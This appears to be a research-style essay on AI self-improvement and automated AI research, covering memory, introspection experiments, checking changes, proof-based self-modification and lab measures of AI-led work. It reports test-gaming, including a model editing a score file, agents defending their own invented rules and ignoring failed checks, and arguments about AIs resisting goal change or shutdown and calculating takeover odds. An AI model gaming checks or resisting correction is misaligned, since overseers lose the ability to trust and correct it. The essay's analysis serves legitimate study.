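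This is the clearest case so far of a machine designing a general learning method that beats the ones people designed. However, all the tests were games with explicit scores, people designed the process that found the rule, and the new rule did not help to search for a better one. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2026) came somewhat closer to ordinary research by using AlphaEvolve to rewrite the code of learning rules for games with several players. The models that proposed the changes were not themselves trained with the rules they found.

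Language models can also learn to write their own training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (SEAL), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave a model with 7 billion weights a passage to read and had it write notes on what the passage implied. They trained a temporary copy of the model on the notes, then questioned the copy without showing it the passage. When a set of notes led to better answers, they trained the original model to write more notes like those.

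Before any training on the passage, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage raised this to only 33.5%, while training on the model's first attempts at notes raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of practice at writing notes, the model scored 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it scored with notes written by the much stronger GPT-4.1. The practice improved the model's ability to learn as well as its knowledge, because the model became better at turning text into something it could learn from. But two rounds are too few to show whether the gains continue, and every trial required questions with known answers and training another copy of the model.

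*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram et al., 2026) applied a similar idea to mathematics problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no successes to reward on such problems, so one copy of the model invented easier problems for a second copy and received a reward when the second copy improved on the hard ones. This helped, even though many of the invented problems had wrong answers. The procedure still needs real problems with reliable answers to tell whether the second copy has improved.

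### Whether a fast learner would come late

Forethought expects AI to match human researchers while still needing far more examples than a person to learn anything new. It compares a company's AI systems working without people to the company's human researchers working without recent AI. The AI could make up for its slow learning with speed, numbers and wide knowledge. In Chollet's terms, it would have acquired the skill of research with comparatively little intelligence.

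An AI that learns slowly would run into trouble if it invented a replacement for the Transformer. Present models understand the Transformer from a vast number of articles, tutorials and programs that use it. No such material would exist for the new design, and one paper describing it would not be enough for a slow learner. The AI might therefore be better at research on the old design than on its own invention. Forethought calls the resulting delay a "paradigm tax". A laboratory could address the problem by generating many worked examples or improving sample efficiency, but both take time. It could also pass over promising new designs, but that would slow progress too.

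Data quality could cause a related delay. Developers now pay experts to demonstrate difficult work and build practice tasks from human-written software. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better examples than any it has seen. Forethought thinks this is possible, for instance by letting a model think for a long time and training the next one on the result.

According to Forethought, neither delay need stop progress from accelerating, because each lengthens every step by about the same proportion. If three steps would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, a 50% delay would make them take 18, 9 and 4.5. But this conclusion depends on the proportion staying constant, and nobody has measured it yet. If the first step took 1.5 times as long as originally scheduled, the second 3 times and the third 6 times, each would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought guesses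 that data problems would be unlikely to more than double the length of a software-driven intelligence explosion.

This implies almost the opposite order to improving learning first. Scale and human data would produce research ability, which would then produce a learner at least as efficient as a person. AI would learn most other jobs quickly only after that. Forethought argues that a learning method found on computer tasks would transfer to the rest of the economy, because learning methods transfer much better than trained networks. For example, AlphaZero's method produced networks that mastered chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Disco57's success on unfamiliar games supports this, though moving from one game to another is a smaller step than moving from software to factory work.

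### Three places to keep a lesson

A system that learns slowly might partly make up for it by never having to learn the same thing twice. A language model can keep a lesson in three places. The first is its context, the text it can read during a task. It can use new information there immediately, but loses it when the task ends unless something saves it. External notes, such as files and databases, last longer, but they help only if the system finds the right one at the right time. A change to the weights makes a lesson available without a search, but it requires training and is harder to inspect or undo.

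Copies of an AI can share what one of them learns, an advantage that Sotala and others noted early on. Suppose it takes two hours to find the cause of a common software fault and one minute to read a note about it. If a thousand copies each find the cause themselves, they spend 2,000 hours in total. If one finds it and the others read its note, the total is about 19 hours.

Lessons stored in weights are harder to pool. A laboratory can easily duplicate one updated model, but if a thousand copies have each updated their weights differently, it cannot simply add the changes together. The changes may push the same weights in conflicting directions. The laboratory could instead collect the copies' experience and train one model on all of it, but that brings back the delay of training.

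### Forgetting and stored mistakes

Training on new material can damage what a network already knows, because the same weights serve many purposes. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) measured this by teaching a model new facts and then retesting it on general-knowledge questions. Updating all the weights cut its score by 89%. LoRA, a common method that trains only a small addition to the network, cut it by 71%. The paper's own method used a model with a large table of memory slots and changed only the slots that the new facts used unusually heavily. The model learned the new facts as well as with the other two methods, and its score fell by 11%.

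SEAL's self-written lessons had the same weakness. As the model learned one passage after another, its performance on the earlier ones declined. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, reported progress. Its method shows a model an example of how to do a task, then uses the model's answers to guide the same model without the example. This moves the lesson from the model's context into its weights while keeping the model close to the way it already writes. In the paper's experiments, a single model learned several skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones. Years of research would require learning far more than several skills, and small losses could add up over that time.

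An agent can learn by keeping notes without overwriting its weights, but the notes can preserve its mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that when an agent retrieves a record of a similar past task, it tends to produce a similar answer. If the old answer was wrong, the agent repeats the error and may store it again as a new example. Checking records before storing them and deleting those that had proved unhelpful raised performance by an average of 10 percentage points compared with keeping every record.

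An agent can lose what it has learned when it rewrites its notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes an agent that solved 66.7% of its tasks with notes of 18,282 tokens, or word pieces. At the next update, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and the agent's success rate fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved without notes. The paper's method avoids this by adding and editing separate entries instead of rewriting the whole file. Slower damage is harder to notice. If each rewrite corrupts 2% of the notes that are still sound, about half of all the notes will contain an error after 35 rewrites.

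Agents have also begun to redesign the memory itself. In *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (2026), Yiming Xiong, Hu and Clune had one agent write programs that determine what another agent stores, how it organises the records and when it retrieves them. The search kept an archive of designs and built on them, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with coding agents. In four kinds of game and simulated household task, the designs it found beat human-made ones. The underlying model and the agent that wrote the designs both stayed fixed, so the improved memory did not make that agent better at designing.

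### Whether memory compounds

Much of what memory adds is a one-time gain. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025), Suzgun and colleagues let GPT-4o keep notes while it played the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Its success rate rose from about 10% to 99% because it found and saved a short program that solves such puzzles. This left almost no room to improve at that game, and the program is of little use elsewhere.

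The same limit applies to research that repeats earlier work. Suppose an AI spends half its time rediscovering things that another copy already knows. A perfect memory would save that time and double the pace of research, but improving memory further would add nothing. The saving grows again only as the AI makes new discoveries worth remembering, and memory alone does not make those discoveries easier.

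The gains from memory compound if the stored lessons are about how to learn or do research. For example, a note that a certain test gives misleading results on small models could improve every later experiment. Zhang and colleagues' hyperagents, which kept a record of which changes had worked, got a head start on a new kind of task, but their final results were not clearly better. No experiment has yet shown that memory makes each round of improvement larger than the last.

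Stored notes cannot fully replace faster learning. They work well for facts and for procedures an AI can follow from a description, but less well when a task requires a new way of representing the problem, just as reading about a piano technique does not enable someone to play it. Forethought expects learning in context to overcome this limit only if models can store something richer than words, such as their own internal states.

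Pooling experience can partly make up for slow learning when the same kind of task comes up often. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would provide about 300 years of experience of a job, enough to teach even a learner much slower than a person. Research on large models provides far fewer examples. If a laboratory completes three very large training runs in a year, it has three results to learn from, however many copies of the AI read them.

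## Self-analysis, checking changes and trusting a successor

A laboratory that completes only three very large training runs a year must avoid wasting one on a bad idea, so it needs to know what is wrong with the current model and what a change would do to it. For this, an AI that works on AI systems must be able to diagnose what limits a system's performance, predict what a change will do, and check whether it did that.

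Suppose a coding agent keeps failing at long jobs. It might examine its failures and find that it loses track of decisions it made in the first hour. It might then predict that keeping a running list of decisions will fix this without slowing down short jobs. To check, it has to try working with and without the list on jobs it didn't use in the diagnosis, because a list designed around ten old failures may help with only those ten.

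### What happens without checking

A system that keeps every change it makes will usually get worse, since most changes to a working program damage it. Suppose that out of 100 changes, 30 multiply a system's ability by 1.05 and 70 multiply it by 0.95. If the system keeps them all, it ends with 12% of its original ability. If it can tell perfectly which changes help, it keeps only those 30 and becomes 4.3 times as able.

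Real checks fall in between. A check that correctly judges 80% of the good changes and 80% of the bad ones keeps 24 good changes and 14 bad ones, and ability rises by 57%. At 60% accuracy, the system keeps 18 good changes and 28 bad ones and loses 43% of its ability. It breaks even at about 71% accuracy. Better diagnosis lowers that threshold. If half of the proposed changes are good, a check has to be right only a little over 51% of the time, but with no check the system still falls to 88% of its starting ability.

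Language models decline in a related way when each generation trains on text that the last one wrote. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes how the training text becomes less varied until the models get worse, which researchers call model collapse. The paper treats this as a separate problem from poor self-knowledge, since even a model that understood itself perfectly would get worse without varied text.

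### Self-understanding or trial and error

Some theorists put self-analysis first because an AI that misjudges its own weaknesses may put its effort into a part that isn't limiting its performance. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, an AI can start to improve itself only after it has a model of itself, has access to its own code and has concluded that its goal requires self-improvement.

The opposing case is that a system can improve itself by trial and error without understanding itself, if the tests are good. Evolution produced the human brain without a theory of brains. Karpathy's *autoresearch* agent made progress even though about 97% of its 700 or so changes failed the test. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on tests, but it makes each edit in response to a diagnosed failure rather than blindly.

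Trial and error becomes less practical the longer each trial takes. Each *autoresearch* trial took five minutes. If each had been a three-month training run, 700 of them in sequence would have taken 175 years. A laboratory can therefore improve a harness with little understanding, but for changes to pretraining it needs good diagnosis and prediction, or small tests whose results reliably hold at large scale.

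Small gains also take many trials to confirm. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, a programmer who thinks a new chess program is 1% better has to run more than 10,000 games against the old one, which takes about a day on a home computer. A result of 5,050 wins to 4,950 is weak evidence, because a program of equal strength would do at least that well about one time in six if no games end in a draw. Detecting an advantage half as large takes four times as many games.

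They expect testing to become a growing burden for a self-improving AI. The number of states a program can be in rises exponentially with the number of its variables, so rare faults are harder to find in a more complex AI. An AI that surpasses people also runs out of problems of known difficulty to test itself on. It could compete against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did, but that works best where the rules determine who has won.

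### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang make the strongest claim for self-analysis. They argue that lasting self-improvement without human help is impossible below a certain level of self-knowledge. They start from an idea of the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s why machines build things simpler than themselves while living things evolve into more complex forms. He thought there was a critical size below which a machine can build only simpler machines, and above which it can build machines at least as complex as itself.

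Von Neumann's design for a self-copying machine has a builder that constructs whatever a tape describes, a copier that duplicates tapes, and a controller. The tape describes all three parts. The controller runs the copier, has the builder construct a new machine from one copy of the tape, and attaches the other copy to the new machine. Because the machine both follows the tape and copies it, the tape does not have to contain a description of itself. Programmers use the same trick to write programs that print their own source code. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 generalizes the trick, so a programmer can write any program as if it already had access to its own code.

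Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use this to define a program that reads its own code, e, and produces a successor, e′:

e′ = M(V(f_T(e)))

Here f_T simulates the program for at most T steps, V evaluates the simulation, and M rewrites the code based on that evaluation. The limit T is necessary because an unlimited simulation might never end. Under their "introspection threshold conjecture", a system can keep modifying itself only if the first self-improving version has this structure.

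They support it with two theorems. The first is that a program of this kind can become any possible program through a finite series of edits, including edits to the part that does the editing. The second is that any finite program able to make every possible edit to itself must contain a description of itself and a part that reads the description. The second theorem assumes that the program isn't given its own code and that it works out its edits itself rather than changing at random.

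The theorems support the conjecture less than they may appear to. In the proof that every program is reachable, the evaluator accepts everything, and the program counts through all possible strings until it reaches the right one. Counting through every string of up to 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, would take 80 trillion years at a billion strings a second. The theorem therefore does not show whether the program will find improvements.

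The necessity theorem excludes the most practical case, a coding agent that can read its own harness from a file as it reads any other program. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang reply that such a system still depends on outside help, but depending on a file system need not limit how much it can improve. Their definition also requires a program to be able to make every possible edit, and to keep that ability after any edit. An AI needs only to be able to make enough useful edits, and no program can literally meet the second requirement, because one possible edit erases the editor.

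Zhang, Yuan and Zhang present their view of current models as an assessment of the evidence, not a consequence of the theorems. They report that models revising their own answers stop improving after a few rounds, and often do worse after trying to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. A language model cannot read its own weights while it runs, because there are far too many to fit into its context. They call the partial self-knowledge of present models "quasi-introspection".

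This evidence fits an introspection threshold, but it fits a simpler explanation at least as well. The stalled systems may have lacked a reliable way to check their work. A model that rereads its own answer gets no new information about whether the answer is right. Coding agents that get this information from tests improve for much longer, without any better access to their own workings.

### What models can report about themselves

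Asking a model why it failed is the easiest way to diagnose the failure, but the answer may be made up. Models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts, so they can produce convincing descriptions whether or not these are accurate. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by placing a known "thought" in a model and asking the model whether it noticed.

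Lindsey found the pattern for a word such as "dust" by recording the network's activity when someone asked the model about dust and subtracting the average activity for other words. He then added this pattern to the network while telling the model that he might inject a thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported and identified the thought before using the word, because otherwise it could have detected the thought by reading its own output. In one failed trial, the model denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and only then reported an injected thought.

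Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so they were not simply making it agreeable. But when Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, just 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection. Models that had gone through pretraining alone did no better than chance, which suggests that later training matters for this ability.

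A report of an injected thought from such a model is therefore informative, but the lack of a report is only weak evidence that nothing was injected. The follow-up *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tells the model that half of the trials contain an injected thought. If a model with Opus 4.1's success rate reports no injection in such a test, the chance that there was one falls only from 50% to about 44%. A self-improving AI that relied on introspection would miss most of its faults, even if the ones it reported were real.

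In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into a model's answer, and the model later called it an accident. When he also injected the word's concept into the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intended. This suggests that the model uses its earlier activity to judge whether it meant to say something. Changing that activity can therefore give the model a false account of its own intentions.

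Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied which part of a model's activity it can put into words. For each word in the vocabulary, they found the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to say that word now or later. They call the collection of these patterns the J-space. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and swapped the pattern for its choice with the pattern for another item.

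For most concepts, the J-space accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variance. Swapping that part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in only 5%, and that effect disappeared when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space.

The J-space matters for reasoning as well as for reports. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers removed the contents of Claude's J-space. Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero. However, the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's activity. In another test, Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude named the language as French but continued the passage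 in fluent Spanish. A model can evidently be wrong about what another part of its network is doing, so asking it may not reveal a fault in its automatic processing.

Researchers disagree about whether models have information about themselves that an outsider could not find out. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite a 2025 study by Binder and colleagues, in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. They also cite a study of 21 models by Siyuan Song and colleagues, who found that a model predicted its own grammatical judgments no better than a similar model did. Song and colleagues propose calling a process introspection only if it is more reliable than observation by a third party or uses fewer resources.

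That standard is useful for self-improvement even if it doesn't settle what introspection is. If another model can diagnose an agent equally well from its logs, the agent needs no special access to itself. An AI could also examine a copy of itself with tools like those of Gurnee and colleagues, which detected the word "ERROR" in Claude's activity while the model read faulty code. Self-analysis might then improve as an ordinary research skill, long before models can reliably answer questions about themselves.

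### Producing answers and judging them

Work is easiest to check when checking it takes less skill than producing it. A person who could not solve a sudoku can still easily check whether a finished one is correct. If a language model can likewise judge answers better than it produces them, it can generate many answers, keep the ones it judges to be right, and train on those.

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly. When it reviews its answers, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Of the answers it accepts, 64% are correct, which is 24 percentage points higher than before the review. If it accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, 40% of the accepted answers would be correct, so the review would not improve accuracy.

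In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Yuda Song and colleagues measured this gap in a range of language models. Relative to the room for improvement, the gap tended to be larger in models pretrained with more computing power. They found little or no gap on questions of factual recall, where a model that doesn't know the answer usually can't recognise it either. When they repeated the procedure, the gains stopped after a few rounds. The mistakes left after the first round are the ones the model failed to spot, so having it judge its answers again helps less each time.

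Agents do not always fix the faults they find. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) audits 100 failures by agents based on twelve models, which had to work out a project's true requirements from evidence. In 21 cases, the agent's own check showed the fault, but the agent submitted its work four times without correcting it. In 25 cases, the agent replaced a documented rule with one of its own and kept defending it. The agent failed to run the decisive test in only 5 cases.

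These agents were doing ordinary project work, so the percentages may not carry over to AI research, but they do suggest that better tests will not help much if agents ignore the results. A search program such as the Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this weakness by automatically using the scores to decide which versions to develop.

### AI researchers and gamed tests

Automated research works well on some problems that come with good tests. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks, in which a user gets round a model's safety training. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time. It proposed training methods and data, tried them, and checked the results on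 several safety benchmarks, while trying to preserve the model's general ability.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not used, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. The agents reached their result through repeated testing, so the comparison does not show that their individual ideas were better.

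*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another account of the same study, describes an experiment that comes closer to self-improvement, in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored close to the released model on the ten failures. Published training procedures for open models use hundreds or thousands of times as much data at this stage. But the experiment covered only the ten failures for which the researchers had tests, so it provides little evidence about faults that nobody has learned to measure.

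Agents trained or told to raise a score sometimes do so without doing the work it is supposed to measure. Anthropic reports that during an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model had to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead. In a separate project described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, automated researchers gamed their measure in ways the human researchers had not foreseen. The human researchers concluded that the main bottleneck in such work was shifting from coming up with ideas and testing them to designing good tests.

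Gaming the test is a worse problem in a self-improvement loop than in a single task, because the loop selects for it. Suppose that one proposed change in 100 exploits a flaw in the test and scores higher than any honest improvement. A search that tries 10 changes has about a 10% chance of finding one that does this. A search that tries 100 has a 63% chance, and one that tries 1,000 is almost certain to find one and rank it first. More computing power then makes the result less trustworthy. If the system with the winning change designs the next version, its successors may inherit the tendency to game tests, along with a false record of progress.

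A laboratory can keep some tests hidden, as Chen and colleagues did, but whenever it uses the results to choose between versions, the search starts to adapt to those tests too. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) adds that the mistakes that survive this process tend to be those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. AI reviewers may not solve this, because models with the same weights or training data can miss the same faults. Three reviewers that each miss 10% of faults would together miss only 0.1% if their errors were independent, but still 10% if they all missed the same faults.

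### Proof in place of tests

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would avoid the weaknesses of testing by requiring a proof that each change is beneficial. The machine starts with a program for solving problems, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, its environment, and the rewards it is trying to maximise. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite for which it can prove:

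u(switch now) > u(keep searching)

Here u is the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life. As soon as the machine finds such a proof, it carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher itself. The right-hand side includes the possibility of finding something better later. If a rewrite would raise expected reward from 100 to 110, but waiting for a better one would raise it to 120, the machine waits. Because future rewrites affect u, the proof also covers any effect on the machine's later ability to improve itself.

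Schmidhuber proved that if the axioms are consistent, every such switch is globally optimal, meaning that, according to the axioms, switching is better than continuing to search. The machine may still have a poor design, and it won't make a good rewrite unless it can prove that the rewrite is good. If the axioms describe the world wrongly, the machine can make a harmful change even when its proof is valid. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that their introspective program becomes equivalent to a Gödel machine if V accepts only proven rewrites and M searches for the proofs.

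Another limit is that, by Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it meets a given standard of performance. A machine can still decide this for many particular programs, or test how a program behaves for a limited time. For a trained network, the more immediate problem is that nobody knows how to write axioms from which its skill at research would follow.

The deepest difficulty arises when a machine tries to build a successor that can prove as much as it can. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Löb's theorem says that if a system of axioms T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can already prove P. So if T could prove this for every statement P, it could prove everything, including falsehoods.

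Suppose an AI acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe, and it considers building a successor with the same rule. It can't check the successor's proofs in advance, since the point of a smarter successor is to find proofs the AI could not. It needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. To get one, it would have to prove in T that T's own proofs can be trusted, which is impossible.

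The AI could approve a successor that uses a weaker system than T. It might start with extra axioms that let it vouch for a successor with a slightly weaker system, and that successor could vouch for one with a weaker system still. If there are ten such levels, this stops working after ten generations. The system also gets weaker each time, whereas self-improvement requires each generation to be able to reason at least as well as the last.

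The obstacle applies to certainty, which nobody has about their own reasoning. Mathematicians train students without first proving that mathematics is consistent. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang settle for approximate trust over a limited number of steps, and mention work by Christiano and colleagues on systems that assign probabilities to statements about themselves. But approximate trust can weaken over a long series of successors. If each successor has a 99% chance of being sound, the chance that 100 in a row are sound is only 37%.

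### What an AI might refuse to change

Some theorists think that an advanced AI would protect its goals from being changed as it improves itself. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI judges any change to itself by its present goals. He imagined an agent that loves books and could change itself into one that enjoys burning them. The agent would refuse because it still loves books and can foresee that they would burn, even though it would be perfectly content after the change.

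Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as an AI that values having certain goals for their own sake, runs short of room to store a complicated goal, or gains by binding itself to carry out a threat. A more basic objection is that his argument assumes an AI with definite goals that it understands and can recognise in a changed version of itself. Present models report their own states unreliably, so they may be unable to tell whether a change has altered their goals. Training can also change what a model pursues without giving it a choice.

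Aiming to keep a goal does not guarantee that an AI will keep it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang derive from their first theorem that a program able to edit all of itself can also edit any safety rule in its code and the evaluator that enforces the rule. They conclude that such rules are secure only if something outside the program enforces them. By the same reasoning, a laboratory should store test scores where the AI cannot change them.

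In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib argued that an AI that protects its goals would have much the same reason as people to fear a more capable AI. If it could not be sure that an improved version would share its goals, that version would threaten those goals and perhaps the AI's own existence. The AI might therefore decline to build one until it knew how to control it.

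Turchin and Denkenberger call the practical side of this the "parent and child" problem. A program that rewrites the code it is running may crash, so the safe method is to change a copy and run that instead. The parent then has to test the child while it can still switch it off, and must be willing to switch itself off if the child is better. Either might resist. A parent that does not know how to give a new AI the right goals faces the same danger its human makers faced.

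They also give a condition under which a hostile AI would decline to improve itself. Suppose it has a 30% chance of taking power as it is. Extensive self-improvement would raise that to 80% if the AI survived the process intact, but the chance of that is only 35%. Its overall chance would then be 28%, so it does better to stay as it is. If the chance of surviving intact rises to 50%, the overall chance becomes 40% and the AI goes ahead. Better methods of checking a successor could therefore make a hostile AI more willing to improve itself.

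The strongest reply to Salib is that much self-improvement poses no such threat. A faster kernel gives the same answers as the old one, and better notes don't change a model's weights. Even a reluctant AI could make these changes, then work on methods of checking a successor, and train a new model only when it trusted those methods. Salib's argument would then affect the order of improvements more than whether they happen. The argument also matters little if people decide whether to train a successor. Claude Sonnet 5 trained another model because researchers had given it that job, and a laboratory could assign the work to a different model if the first refused.

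Competition could also overcome an AI's caution. Turchin and Denkenberger distinguish gradual changes, such as learning or new subprograms, from radical ones, such as a new core algorithm. They conclude in general that an AI will prefer gradual changes because they are safer and more predictable, but in their more detailed account the choice depends on the AI's situation. A young AI that has to outdo its makers and rivals would favour radical changes, and many such AIs would probably fail in the attempt. An AI with very little time would postpone radical changes because they take long to prepare. A mature AI with no rivals would proceed slowly, in small steps.

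Small changes are easier to undo but not always easier to check. As in chess engine testing, an AI needs 100 times as many trials to confirm a gain a tenth as large. An AI that compares each version only with the previous one may also miss a slow shift in its goals, because each step looks harmless. It could also compare each version with the original, but that works only while the original's goals still make sense for the tasks the new version can do.

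## Which AI research skills are automated first

AI research involves writing code, running experiments and choosing which questions to test. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, asked AI researchers which parts of their work machines would take over. The researchers considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas and expected coding to change first, as it has so far.

Engineering is automated first mainly because it is easy to check. A developer can train a model on programming problems by running each attempt against tests and rewarding the ones that pass. If a test takes a minute, one machine can check 1,440 attempts a day. It may take three months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, which gives only four results a year, and even those are unclear because a good idea can fail through poor execution. Once the model is trained, researchers also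 risk little by delegating work to it if they can confirm the result in minutes.

How hard people find a task matters less than how easily the result can be checked. Within a year, Claude overtook skilled people at speeding up training code, because a clock and some correctness tests are enough to judge the result. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, apply similar reasoning to the whole field. They think companies may automate AI research before most other work, because it is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and the companies have unmatched data on it.

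### Writing code

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have said 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The company considers the 80% figure conservative, because it cannot trace every line Claude wrote, and the remainder includes code that other programs generated.

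The share of code that Claude writes does not measure how much Claude does unaided. An engineer could describe every function in detail, or give Claude a goal and come back the next day, and Claude would write all the code either way.

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times what an engineer merged per day in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to write more code by hand than they did then, so AI probably wrote much of that 20% too.

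Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good, though they don't all agree. People now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, so Claude also checks every proposed change for faults. A retrospective test found that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website for Claude.

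### Running experiments

An experiment is harder to check than a program, because it can run correctly and still not answer the question. AI does best when someone has already fixed the goal and the measure of success. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The project measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models at production scale.

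Claude has also improved at less well-defined work. On the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff give it, its success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. One such task was to find out why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the cause in about two hours, which would normally have taken a person two to three days. The trend is only approximate, because another Claude model judges whether each session succeeded and the mix of tasks changes over time.

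In September, OpenAI claimed to have reached the milestone of an automated "research intern", which *Research acceleration* (2026) describes as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour.

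However, when agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed human help at least once in over half of them. The definition of an intern allows for this, but needing help limits how many agents one person can run. If ten agents each need help every five hours, the researcher has to step in every half hour on average.

OpenAI also ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. Its computing power grew over the same period, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

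### How much of the research AI leads

Both companies use tools from Epoch AI to track the spread of AI through research. Epoch AI divided the work of a leading AI company into six categories, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. The categories contain more than sixty tasks, and Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular public figures on how much AI research is done by AI. On Anthropic's scale, AI "collaborates" at level 3, where it does large parts of a task under close human direction. It "leads" at level 4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and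 26% in August. It collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work, but did not reach level 5 in any area. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that an AI at level 5 would identify a problem, work out what to do, test a solution and deploy it with no human involvement.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work carries risk. Written records can also mislead an unbiased rater. If a researcher privately rejects three of Claude's drafts and posts the fourth, Claude may appear to have led the work.

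An index that counts tasks above a threshold can also jump while ability rises slowly. Suppose Claude's share of every task grew steadily from 60% in February to 78% in August, and leading a task required a 75% share. The index would stay at zero through June and reach 100% in July. Real tasks would cross the threshold at different times, but the index's rise from under 1% to 26% still doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful.

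OpenAI used Epoch AI's categories to sort the text its agents produced. The agents did more of every kind of research work in August than in January, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of their output. This fits the expected order but is weak evidence for it, because plans are short. A decision to drop a project may take one sentence, while the project's code may run to ten thousand lines.

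### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement more directly. It collected 129 moments when a researcher took a wrong turn in a real research session. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the first model's next step was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026.

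Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher could have done better, so it warns against treating the scores as a fair comparison of models and researchers. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers choose a weak next step at one moment in ten and a strong one at the other nine, a model with scores of 64% and 20% would have the better idea about 24% of the time. Its advice could still help a researcher with the judgement to recognise those cases.

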